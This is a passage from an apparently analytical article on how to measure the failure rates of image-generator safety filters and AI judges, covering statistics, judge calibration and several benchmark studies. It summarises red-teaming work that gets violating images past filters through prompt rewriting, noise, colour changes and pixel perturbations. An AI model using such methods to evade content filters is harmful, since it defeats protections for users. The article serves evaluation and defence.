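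| Misses | Usual error bars | Exact 95% interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.8% | 0% to 16.1% |
| 1 of 20 | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.1% to 24.9% | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| 5 of 20 | 6.0% to 44.0% | 8.7% to 49.1% | 11.2% to 46.9% |

The usual method is obviously wrong in the first two rows, where it implies that a filter with no failures in 20 images is perfect and then gives a negative failure rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated data and found that the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 trials. They consider exact intervals a little too wide, though that seems fine for a safety claim, and prefer either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation that stays between 0% and 100%.

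The exact interval for 5 misses in 20 is 9% to 49%. It excludes 3.9%, consistent with the earlier calculation, but it is wide. Twenty images can therefore be enough to show that a prompt is unusual, but too few to estimate its miss rate precisely. With 50 misses in 200, the interval would be roughly 19% to 32%.

### Why 100 paraphrases are not 100 trials

All of this requires independent trials. Suppose a tester writes 100 paraphrases of one request and the filter blocks every resulting picture. The tester then uses the rule of three to claim a miss rate below 3%. If the paraphrases all produce much the same picture, the filter probably blocks every one for the same reason, so the test gives good evidence about that kind of picture but almost none about other kinds.

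Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of variants in each family and r is the correlation between results within a family. The correlation is 0 if one variant's result doesn't help predict the others, and 1 if the results always agree. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective number of independent trials. For 100 paraphrases with r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so they are worth about 3 independent trials. Adding more paraphrases barely raises the effective number, because it cannot exceed 1/r for one family.

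A better test might have 30 families of 20 variants, for a total of 600 prompts. With r = 0.3 again, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, and the effective number of trials is about 90. If each prompt yields one violating image and the filter catches them all, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/90, or 3.3%, on the miss rate.

Kaur warns against this last step because the design effect corrects the variance of an average and doesn't produce a real sample size for an exact interval. She recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own miss rate. In this example, the model gives an upper limit of about 1.7%. Ignoring the families would give 0.5%, and if all the variants in a family agreed, the test would amount to 30 trials and the limit would be 9.5%. The limit therefore depends heavily on the assumed correlation. A test with no failures can't show whether failures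 cluster, so the tester has to estimate the correlation from other tests.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how strong the correlation between related questions can be. One test of language models consists of 250 maths questions, each in ten languages. Treating the translations as related made the standard error 1.88 times larger. This implies a design effect of about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as roughly 700 independent ones. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled. The correlation may well be different for image filters, but a tester who translates one forbidden request into ten languages shouldn't count it as ten independent trials without checking.

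Running the same prompt repeatedly creates the same problem. OpenAI did this in April for the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0, because the first run had produced too few violating images to measure recall well. The extra runs helped, but they added data only on prompts OpenAI already had. Miller's formula gives the variance of the average as (V + W/K)/n when a tester runs each of n prompts K times, where V is the variance between prompts and W is the average variance between runs of the same prompt. Raising K shrinks only W/K, so the tester needs more prompts to reduce the rest.

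None of these corrections is new or difficult. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, contains only statistical routines that are decades old.

### The average and the worst case

A tester who draws prompts at random from a stated range, such as requests for violent film scenes in ten languages, can estimate an upper limit for the average miss rate over that range. The sample cannot give an upper limit for the worst-case miss rate, which is the rate on the prompt that gets violating images through most often, unless we assume that the filter treats untested prompts much like tested ones.

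Suppose a filter always fails on 1 in 100,000 prompts and never on the rest. A test of 3,000 random prompts has a 97% chance of missing the bad ones. The tester would then report a failure rate below 0.1%, which is correct because the average is 0.001%. But the failure rate on the bad prompts is 100%, and once somebody posts one of them, thousands of people may use it. The average over the original range of prompts then no longer predicts how often the filter fails for users. Kaur argues more generally that finding no failures on one distribution of prompts puts no limit on the failure rate under another, unless something links the two.

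*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that if a failure's true probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n will almost always contain no failures, whether the probability is 1 in 10 billion or far smaller. One way to estimate such small probabilities, used in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), is to break a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If 1 case in 100 reaches a warning level, and 1 in 100 of those goes on to fail, the overall rate is 1 in 10,000, and a tester can estimate each step from a few thousand cases.

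*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) takes the ten highest failure probabilities among prompts in a small test and extrapolates to the highest that a much larger set would contain. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases involving dangerous information. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation. A developer could try the method on an image filter, but the larger set came from the same source as the smaller one. Jones and colleagues didn't test users who change their prompts in response to refusals, as Mindgard did.

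Finding a failure is much more informative about the worst case than failing to find one. If one prompt gets 5 of 20 violating images past the filter in a fresh run, the worst-case miss rate is very probably at least 9%, however well the filter does on average. Xie and colleagues raised the chance of getting a sexual image from DALL·E 3 from zero to over 50% by rewriting prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof", which doesn't require a representative sample.

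A skilled search that finds nothing can also be good evidence, but the number of prompts doesn't measure how strong that evidence is. If an expert sends 100 prompts and chooses each one based on the result of the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. If a campaign would beat a weak filter 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time, a failed campaign multiplies the odds that the filter is strong by nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence on whether the failure rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. To use this argument, testers have to measure how often their campaigns beat a system with a known weakness, and Kaur says that almost no laboratory publishes that figure.

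## Who decides that an image breaks the rules

The calculations so far assume that we know which images break the policy. In a real test, a judge has to decide this. The judge can be a person, but it is usually a model, because labelling thousands of disturbing pictures by hand is slow and unpleasant.

The judge's mistakes change the measured miss rate. In OpenAI's April test, that rate was 27 in 685, or 3.9%. If 10 of the 27 misses were actually permitted images, the rate would be 17 in 675, or 2.5%. If the judge had instead overlooked 10 more misses, it would be 37 in 695, or 5.3%.

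### How a judge's errors distort a result

A judge, like a filter, can be measured by its recall. It can also be measured by its precision, which is the share of the images it flags that actually break the rules. Testers usually calculate both by treating human labels as correct.

Suppose a judge flags 80% of violating images and 5% of permitted ones. Three image generators each deliver 1,000 pictures for 1,000 test prompts, and the judge labels them all.

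| Violating images (of 1,000) | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | True bypass rate | Measured bypass rate | Judge's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 2% | 6.5% | 25% |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 600 | 480 | 20 | 60% | 50% | 96% |

The same judge more than triples the lowest rate and understates the highest. Its recall is 80% every time, but its precision depends on how many permitted images it could flag by mistake. Good filters let few violating images through, so testing one gives results like those in the first row, where most reported failures are false alarms.

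The judge's false alarms also make a filter's recall look worse than it is. If the judge labels a permitted image as violating and the filter correctly lets it through, that counts as a miss.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula. If θ is the true share of violating images, q₁ is the judge's recall and q₀ is the share of permitted images that it correctly leaves alone, the expected share of flagged images is

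p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the first row of the table, this is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1), or 2%, which is the true rate. But the tester has to know the judge's error rates quite precisely. If the judge wrongly flagged 4% of permitted images instead of 5%, the corrected rate would be 3.3%, and at 6% it would be 0.7%. Estimating a 5% false positive rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 permitted images with human labels.

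The judge's error rates also have to hold for the images in the test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied comparisons of two models that use one set of error rates to correct the judge's results for both. If the judge makes different mistakes on each model's output, the corrected comparison can favour the wrong model with high apparent confidence. Fiedler found a real case of this in results from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions for language models.

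### Comparing judges with people

In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) tested judges on pictures from current image generators. They work for the AI company White Circle, and *RISE* presents software that searches for prompts that get past filters. To check the software's results, members of the team labelled about 1,300 generated images as "no or weak violation", "borderline" or "explicit violation". Only the last counted as a violation. The labellers had little guidance and no worked examples.

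The paper reports how well the labellers agreed using Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose two people each label a random 10% of images as violating. They will agree on 82% of the images, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, although their labels mean nothing. Kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa measures how much two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If two people agreed on 90% of the images, and chance alone would produce 82% agreement, kappa would be 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. Fleiss' kappa allows more than two labellers.

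The team's kappa for nudity was between 0.46 and 0.57, depending on the product. It was lower for the other categories, at 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate. Fleiss' kappa counts one "borderline" label and one "explicit" label as a complete disagreement, so these numbers may understate how well the labellers agreed on clear cases. But the labellers were colleagues on the same project, and strangers might well agree less.

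Kharlapenko and colleagues then compared five automatic judges with the human labels. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a multimodal model from Google, written criteria for each category. InternVL2 is an open multimodal model, and CLIP-NSFW uses CLIP to detect sexual images. The other two are NudeNet and Q16. The table gives precision and then recall for nudity, in percent.

| Judge | DALL·E 3 | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana 2 | Leonardo.ai |
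|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67 / 70 | 68 / 71 | 56 / 91 | 87 / 76 |
| InternVL2 | 35 / 79 | 33 / 95 | 29 / 95 | 70 / 83 |
| CLIP-NSFW | 25 / 11 | 63 / 57 | 28 / 77 | 70 / 95 |
| NudeNet | 67 / 8 | 71 / 24 | 17 / 5 | 88 / 55 |
| Q16 | 27 / 57 | 80 / 19 | 22 / 9 | 58 / 87 |

Q16 doesn't cover sexual content, so its poor results are no surprise, but NudeNet's are more worrying.

The choice of judge can change a paper's conclusions. People found violations in 53 of the 189 DALL·E 3 images, or 28%. Precision and recall figures imply that NudeNet flagged about 6 of the images and InternVL2 about 120, so a tester would have reported a violation rate of 3% with NudeNet and 63% with InternVL2. Gemini flagged about 55, close to the human count, but only because its roughly 18 false alarms nearly offset its 16 misses.

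All five judges did best overall on Leonardo.ai, where more than half of the pictures broke the rules. NudeNet caught 55% of the violations there and at most 24% on the other three products. This is probably because strict filters block the obvious pictures, so the violations that get through are hard to recognise. A judge that does well on obvious pornography may therefore do poorly on images that get past a good filter.

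These figures are rough. NudeNet's 24% is 5 out of only 21 violating images from GPT-Image-2, with an exact 95% interval of about 8% to 47%. The team also chose its main set of nude images partly by Gemini's scores, taking extra pictures from the top of the range. This probably inflates Gemini's recall, because the set contains too few of the low-scoring pictures where its misses would be.

What even a calibrated judge flags depends on its threshold. In a set of 582 sexual images, people labelled 216 (37%) as explicit violations. Gemini caught 84% of these violations at a threshold of 0.7 and 39% at 0.8. I calculate from the reported precision and recall that it flagged about 60% of all the images at 0.5, 45% at 0.7 and 15% at 0.8.

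Some models also refuse to judge certain pictures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each left more than 200 unscored. Excluding those pictures would bias the result if the models refuse the worst ones most often.

### What happened to earlier success rates

Kharlapenko and colleagues also ran three earlier methods for finding prompts that get past filters. They first scored each run with the kind of judge the method normally uses, then scored the same pictures again with Gemini.

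| Method | Success under its usual judge | Success under calibrated Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven red teaming | 100% | 0% |
| FGPI (the team's own version) | 55 of 75 prompts (73.3%) | 5 of 75 prompts (6.7%) |
| RPG-RT | 17 of 33 prompts (52%) | 3 of 990 images (0.3%) |

The second row is the fairest comparison because both figures count prompts. The third row makes the fall look larger than it was, because it counts prompts before and images after, with 30 images for each prompt. Three images can come from one, two or three prompts, so the success rate per prompt still fell sharply, from 52% to between 3% and 9%.

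All three methods learn from the judge's scores, which helps explain why the judges did so badly. If a judge sometimes wrongly flags a harmless picture, the software is rewarded for producing more like it. NudeNet had a precision of 67% on the team's labelled DALL·E 3 images. In the RPG-RT run, also on DALL·E 3, it flagged at least 17 images, and Gemini confirmed no more than 3. A judge's precision on an ordinary sample therefore doesn't carry over to images that software has optimised to score highly with that judge.

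Papers on these methods have reported success rates on DALL·E 3 of 31% for RPG-RT and 86% for FGPI. After the rescoring, such numbers can't be taken as the share of prompts that produce a violating image. Claims that filters are easily beaten need much better evidence when they rely on a judge whose ratings nobody has compared with people's.

But the rescoring doesn't prove that the filters are strong. Gemini missed 30% of the violating DALL·E 3 images in the calibration set, and the team's own method still got some human-confirmed violations past every product it tested. The team was also comparing its method with rivals, so it stood to benefit if they did badly. It had to rebuild FGPI without the original code, and the ten prompts from RPG-RT's original evaluation were not public. These problems limit what we can infer about the published success rates, but they can't explain why two judges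 gave such different results on the same pictures.

Even without judge error, old success rates can mislead because they were measured against much weaker defences. Three other methods worked on at least 92% of attempts against older open models when the team reproduced them, but scored zero on DALL·E 3, even under the methods' own judges.

### Different judges, similar rankings

A judge that misestimates how often two systems produce violations can still rank them correctly. In the formula above, the measured rate p rises with the true rate θ as long as the judge is better than chance. If the judge's error rates are the same for both systems, the one with the higher true rate will also have the higher measured rate, apart from sampling noise.

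In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on sets of pictures containing different shares of unsafe images, then ran four classifiers on 10,000 pictures generated by each version. The table shows the percentage of these pictures that each classifier flagged for two of the versions.

| Unsafe share of training images | LlavaGuard | ShieldGemma 2 | Llama Guard 3 | Stable Diffusion filter |
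|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6 | 19.3 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 1.2% | 20.6 | 22.9 | 11.0 | 12.0 |

The rates differ about twofold on the same images, which the researchers attribute to the classifiers' different policies, coverage and strictness. But every classifier ranked the full-size versions, including one trained on 5% unsafe images, in the same order. This agreement is useful because LlavaGuard had also picked out the unsafe training images, so its results alone might have reflected its own peculiarities.

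Comparing rates across judges would have given the wrong answer. The version trained on some unsafe images scored 11.0% under Llama Guard 3, and the cleaner version scored 19.3% under ShieldGemma 2. Someone who found these rates in separate papers could easily conclude that the cleaner version was worse.

Adjusting for how strict each judge is also wouldn't help, because which judge flags more depends on the set of images. Llama Guard 3 flagged 12.8% of the 7.9 million training images, about ten times as many as LlavaGuard, but only about half as many as LlavaGuard among the generated pictures in the table.

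Rankings are less reliable when the systems compared are very different. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* compares five generators built on multimodal language models with two versions of Stable Diffusion. Two people labelled 400 of the pictures, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.786, and settled disagreements by discussion. To judge the pictures, the researchers mainly used OpenAI's Moderation API, which matched these labels best of the three checkers tested. It still got about 43 of the 400 wrong, which would be far too many for measuring a bypass rate of 1% or 2%.

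They then repeated the analysis with the second-best checker and again found that the multimodal generators generally produced more unsafe pictures, though individual rankings changed. On a set of long, detailed prompts, both versions of Stable Diffusion had lower unsafe rates than the other five generators under the Moderation API. Under the second checker, a multimodal generator called Janus had the lowest rate of the seven, at 31%, while the two versions of Stable Diffusion had rates of 34% and 38%.

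The violence results in *RISE* show why Gemini's scores need separate calibration for each product. In Gemini's raw scores, Nano Banana 2's bypass rate was about 17 points higher than GPT-Image-2's, but adjusting for Gemini's precision on each product cut the gap to about 2 points. This adjustment removes false alarms but doesn't add the violations Gemini missed, so the 2-point gap is still uncertain.

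### When the judge resembles the filter

Suppose a filter blocks 90 of 100 violating images, and a judge also recognises 90 of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, the filter will have blocked about 81 of the 90 images that the judge labels as violating, so its measured recall will be about 90%, which is correct. But if the judge misses the same 10 images as the filter, the filter will have blocked all 90 of the images that the judge labels as violating, and its measured recall will be 100%.

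Two large models with similar training could realistically make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models' errors overlap more when the models share a developer or a base architecture, and when they are individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Choosing a different type of judge may not solve the problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), specialised decision models and general language models made correlated errors when grading text.

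Those studies are about text, but the results in *RISE* suggest that the same thing happens with images. Kharlapenko and colleagues compared Gemini with six other models on the 582 sexual images and found 75% to 84% agreement. They reasonably offer this as evidence that their criteria don't depend on Gemini's peculiarities, but the models could agree and still be wrong.

Based on the reported precision and recall, Gemini disagreed with the human labels on about 19% of the images, and GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, on about 17%. The two models gave different verdicts on 16% of the images, and exactly one of them was wrong each time. Both were therefore wrong on about (19 + 17 − 16) / 2 = 10% of the images, compared with about 3% if their errors were unrelated. Some of these may be ambiguous pictures with questionable human labels, but a judge from another company clearly isn't an independent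 check.

Taking ten votes from the same model, as OpenAI's grader does, reduces random errors, but it doesn't help when the model consistently fails to recognise a kind of picture. People can find such pictures by labelling a random sample of the images that both the filter and the judge passed.

### Why people disagree about violence

Human labels are a weaker standard for violence than for nudity. *RISE* reports that its labellers agreed less about violence, and that Gemini's precision as a judge of graphic violence was only 53% on DALL·E 3, 50% on GPT-Image-2 and 38% on Nano Banana 2. One example is a red liquid that looks like blood in a scene where the surrounding objects suggest something harmless. When people can't agree on such a picture, some of Gemini's apparent errors are disagreements about the policy.

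High recall for violence can also be misleading. InternVL2 and Q16 caught every violent image from all three products by flagging almost everything. Of 104 pictures from Nano Banana 2, people labelled 20 as violating, and InternVL2 flagged about 100. As expected for a nudity detector, NudeNet caught none of the violent pictures from the two products the team tested it on.

A larger study found a similar difference between sexual and violent images. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 1,000 generated images from 637 people in the United States and Britain. They also compared how each image was labelled by LlavaGuard, by ShieldGemma and by a majority of raters trained in safety policy. All three labelled 51 of the 300 sexual images (17%) unsafe, but only 21 of the 250 violent ones (8%). Each labelled between 24% and 34% of the whole set unsafe,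 but they often disagreed about which images those were.

The 637 raters' overall reliability was only 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Rastogi and colleagues deliberately favoured images that had divided earlier raters, so agreement on ordinary images should be higher. They also asked how harmful each picture was, not whether it broke a written rule. Someone may find a war photograph very harmful and still think a policy should allow it. The raters' backgrounds also made some difference. A woman's rating of harm to herself had a 0.55 probability of being higher than a man's, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

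Trained experts are not consistently stricter or more lenient than other raters. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports that experts disagreed with other raters less about sexual and violent images than about images reflecting social biases. But the experts considered some violent images unsafe that the other raters considered safe.

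Part of the difficulty is deciding how much context to give the judge. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) compares an automatic judge with people on 229 results of malicious image-editing requests. They agreed on 93% of cases when assessing safety in context, but on only 80% when assessing the edited picture alone. For pictures made from text, the figures were 92% and 93% respectively. An edited picture can look harmless to someone who doesn't know what the user changed, so a test of image editing can give different results depending on whether the judge sees the original picture and the request.

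## Tests of classifiers on fixed sets of images

Researchers can test filters directly by running several classifiers on the same set of human-labelled pictures and comparing the results with the labels. This isolates the classifier, because there is no prompt filter and no generator whose output changes from run to run, and anyone with the pictures can repeat the test.

The design leaves out which pictures a real product would draw, and for which prompts. Suppose a filter misses 2% of violating photographs and 30% of violating paintings. On a set in which 90% of the violating pictures are photographs, its miss rate is

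0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%

If a popular prompt makes the generator render every scene as a painting, the miss rate for people using that prompt is 30%, even though the filter hasn't changed. The researchers chose the 90% figure when they collected the test set. In a product, the mix of images depends on what users ask for and what the generator produces in response.

### UnsafeBench

Qu and colleagues built UnsafeBench, which many later studies have reused. They took pictures from LAION-5B, a huge collection from web pages, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures, mostly from Stable Diffusion. They searched both with 158 keywords covering 11 categories from an old OpenAI content policy, including sexual content, violence, self-harm and hate. Three of the researchers labelled the 12,932 results, with only moderate agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47). After they set aside 2,786 pictures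 that they couldn't classify, such as blurry ones, 4,048 violating and 6,098 permitted pictures remained.

They then tested eight classifiers, all from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are dated. The table gives F1 scores, with a dash where a classifier doesn't cover the category. LLaVA and InstructBLIP are open multimodal models, MultiHeaded is the classifier from the Unsafe Diffusion project, and NSFW Detector uses CLIP to detect sexual content.

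| Classifier | Sexual, real | Sexual, AI-generated | Violent, real | Violent, AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LLaVA | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 0.83 | 0.73 | – | – |
| NSFW Detector | 0.78 | 0.68 | – | – |
| NudeNet | 0.65 | 0.60 | – | – |
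| Q16 | – | – | 0.69 | 0.61 |

All four classifiers that cover both categories did better on sexual pictures than on violent ones, whether real or generated. Part of this gap may come from the share of pictures in each category that are violating. *KidsNanny*, a report by Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026) on their company's child-safety filter, lists 683 violating and 371 permitted pictures in the sexual category. A classifier that flagged all of them would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 65%, for an F1 score of 0.79. With real and generated pictures combined, only GPT-4V beat that, at 0.85. In the other ten categories combined, 37% of the pictures are violating, and flagging everything would score 0.54. If the violent category has a similar mix, a classifier could be equally good at detecting both kinds of content and still score lower on violence.

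NSFW Detector, NudeNet and Q16 were trained only on real pictures, and all three did worse on AI-generated ones. So did GPT-4V and the Stable Diffusion filter. MultiHeaded, which was trained on generated pictures, did better on them than on real ones, and so did LLaVA. Generated pictures are therefore harder for some classifiers but not all, and developers can probably reduce the drop in performance by training on them.

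Qu and colleagues noticed two common features in the images that the weaker classifiers got wrong, artistic styles and grids of several small pictures. To test whether these features caused the errors, they made the increasingly artistic versions of photographs described earlier, and also versions arranged as grids. Stronger styles led to more errors, and larger grids generally did too. The researchers could use only 17 of the 40 original photographs, so the experiment supports the explanation but does not measure the size of the effect. An ordinary prompt could easily produce either feature.

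Classifiers also tend to score higher on pictures from the set they were trained on. When the researchers trained LLaVA on 80% of UnsafeBench, it scored 0.84 on the remaining pictures, compared with 0.72 for GPT-4V. The trained model scored 0.68 on 800 AI-generated pictures from a different set.

### Newer classifiers, measured by different people

Researchers have since tested many newer classifiers, often on the same pictures. One is ShieldGemma 2, an open model from Google that covers sexual content, violence and dangerous activities. Google's own report, *ShieldGemma 2* (Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2025), gives two scores for sexual content, and Panchal and colleagues measured a third. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the model on UnsafeBench without separating the categories.

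| Who measured ShieldGemma 2 | Pictures and labels | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Google's own generated pictures, sexual policy | 0.89 |
| Panchal and colleagues | UnsafeBench, sexual category, original labels | 0.77 |
| Zeng and colleagues | UnsafeBench, sexual category, relabelled under Google's policy | 0.64 |
| Song and colleagues | UnsafeBench, categories not separated | 0.47 |

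The highest score was measured on pictures that Google made with its in-house pipeline, at the threshold that worked best. The lowest score is probably low because the test included kinds of content that ShieldGemma 2 was not meant to catch. None of the four scores is wrong, but any one alone would give a poor idea of the model.

ShieldGemma 2's F1 score of 0.77 is also misleadingly high. The classifier caught 94% of the violating pictures, but its precision was 65%, the same as for a classifier that flags everything. The table gives results for six classifiers on these 1,054 sexual-category pictures, with false positive rates calculated from the published precision and recall.

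| Classifier | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| FalconsAI | 41% | 7% |
| Freepik | 76% | 21% |
| NudeNet | 78% | 51% |
| LlavaGuard | 83% | 25% |
| KidsNanny | 89% | 33% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 94% | about 90% |

Panchal and colleagues work for the company that makes KidsNanny, a conflict of interest they acknowledge. Their numbers for the other classifiers are still useful, because they also ran every classifier on 11,685 pictures without people. Each classifier flagged only about 1% of these, whereas ShieldGemma 2 flagged about 90% of the permitted pictures that came from searches for sexual content. A false positive rate therefore means little unless we know what the permitted pictures were. *SingGuard* (2026), which introduces another benchmark, argues that many test sets contain few sensitive but permitted pictures, such as medical or artistic ones, so a model can score well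 by blocking too much.

Xu and colleagues also tested SafeVision, the model they developed. It beat GPT-4o by 9 and 16 percentage points in accuracy on the two image sets they built themselves. On UnsafeBench, which other people built, its lead was only 1.1 points, with 71.4% accuracy against GPT-4o's 70.3%. Labelling every picture in UnsafeBench safe would be right 60% of the time.

### Tiny changes to the pixels

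UnsafeBench also includes the robustness test in which researchers calculate changes too small to see. If each pixel value lies between 0 and 1, the altered picture is

x′ = x + δ, where no value in δ is larger than 0.01 in either direction

Qu and colleagues drew 500 pictures that a classifier had judged correctly, altered them, and counted how many it still judged correctly. They repeated this three times. With random noise of this size, the five conventional classifiers still judged at least 99.9% of the pictures correctly. With changes calculated by one method, that fell to 0.3% or less. LLaVA still judged 71% of real pictures and 59% of generated ones correctly under the same method.

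The published averages hide this contrast because they weight random noise the same as each calculated attack. The Stable Diffusion filter's average on real pictures is 41%, although one of the attacks succeeded against it every time.

These results are weak evidence of how a filter handles varied prompts. Only very specific pixel changes fool the classifier, since random noise of the same size does not. A user who rewords a prompt doesn't use the filter's gradients, so the new picture is very unlikely to contain one of these patterns. The new picture will also differ from the old one by far more than 0.01 in most pixels, so even a classifier that passed the pixel test perfectly could misclassify it.

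The test also starts only from pictures that the classifier labels correctly, so violating pictures that it already misses don't count against it. A classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score. LLaVA was the most robust of the seven classifiers tested, but it was much worse than Q16 at recognising real violent pictures, with an F1 score of 0.41 against 0.69.

### Visible changes and commercial services

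In *Old Tricks, New Models* (July 2026), Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues tested larger changes on three commercial services for checking images: OpenAI's Moderation API, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch. They applied seven simple changes that altered colours, blurred the image or added noise. None required knowledge of how the services work.

The researchers first ran all three services on 1,000 pornographic pictures. The table gives each loss as a share of the pictures that the service had flagged before the change. For noise, they used the strongest version that kept the picture above 0.6 on a standard similarity score, where 1 means identical.

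| Service | Flagged before any change | Lost after colour changes | Lost after one kind of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 96.2% | 1.8% to 44.0% | 45.5% |
| Google | 98.5% | 0.8% to 6.3% | 31.7% |
| OpenAI | 91.2% | 1.3% to 8.1% | 30.4% |

Google's service held up best against changes of colour. Amazon's handled two of the three changes well, but the third cut the share of pictures it caught from 96% to roughly 54%. The noise caused large losses for all three services. The comparison between them is less certain because they report their results differently. The researchers had to decide what counted as a block, and chose any label for Amazon but a rating of at least "likely" for Google.

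When there was no limit on how much noise could change a picture, OpenAI's classifier eventually stopped flagging every picture it had originally flagged. Some of these reversals may have been correct, because noise can degrade a picture so much that it no longer shows anything forbidden.

The researchers also tested OpenAI's service on the sexual, violent and self-harm pictures in UnsafeBench. Colour changes removed between 16% and 35% of its flags on these pictures, compared with 1% to 8% on pornography. Averaged over all the changes, the service generally kept the largest share of its flags on violent pictures and the smallest on self-harm pictures.

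This doesn't show that the service is good at recognising violence. It had flagged only 704 of the 3,010 pictures in these three categories, although the sexual category alone contains 683 that UnsafeBench labels as violating. Either the service missed many pictures or its policy is much narrower than UnsafeBench's. If it flagged only the most obvious violent scenes, we would expect it to still flag them after a change of colour or some blur.

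Users of a hosted generator can't make these edits before the output filter runs, but asking for a photographic style can produce unusual colours, soft focus or grain, just as other requests produce paintings or grids. The edits that caused the largest losses in the table look more like technical faults than styles, so ordinary prompts should rarely produce similar images. When a generator applies a style, it may also change the people, lighting and composition, which none of these edits do. The study therefore shows that surface appearance affects current services, but its percentages can't be used to estimate how often a prompt would get a picture past them.

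### The same picture under different rules

Most fixed sets give each picture one correct label. PolicyShiftBench, which Song and colleagues introduced in 2026, pairs each picture with several written policies and tests whether a classifier changes its verdict when it should. For example, one policy might allow nudity in medical teaching while another forbids it everywhere. The set has 2,000 cases built from 265 pictures.

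Three AI models recorded facts about each picture, such as whether it showed a real weapon or a medical setting. A program then applied each policy's rules to the majority answers to produce the labels. Human reviewers considered 95% of the labels they checked reasonable. People who judged the cases without seeing the labels were right 88% of the time on one half of the set and 90% on the other.

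The benchmark's main measure, the Policy Shift Score, uses pairs of policies that require opposite verdicts on the same image. A model gets credit for a pair only if it judges the image correctly under both policies. For example, if two policies allow a war-film poster and a third forbids it, the poster yields two such pairs. A model that always blocks would score 0, and one that flipped a coin would score about 25. Always blocking would still earn an F1 score of about 67 out of 100, because roughly half the cases are violations.

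| Model | F1 score (of 100) | Policy Shift Score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 36.1 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

The first three models are specialised safety classifiers, and all did far worse on the Policy Shift Score than coin flips would. They tended to give a picture the same verdict whatever the policy was. The general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google did much better, but got only about half the pairs right. The researchers' own model, which they had trained on pairs of this kind, scored highest. It scored 70.4 on the half of the benchmark with policies that weren't in its training, so it hadn't just memorised the rules.

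OpenAI says one advantage of its own monitor is that the company can fix it by rewriting its policy. Song and colleagues didn't test that monitor, but if it behaves as GPT-5.4 did in their study, a new rule would often fail to change the verdict, and OpenAI would need to test each revision on pictures near the new boundary.

### Sexual and violent content compared

Several of these studies suggest that classifiers handle sexual content better than violence. On Google's own pictures, GPT-4o mini had an F1 score of 0.80 for sexual content and 0.57 for violence. The difference came from false alarms. The model caught 98% of the sexual violations and all of the violent ones, but Zeng and colleagues' figures imply that it also flagged about 29% of the permitted pictures in the sexual test and 70% in the violence test. A company using it to filter violence would have more trouble with wrongly blocked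 pictures, such as war-film posters, than with missed violations.

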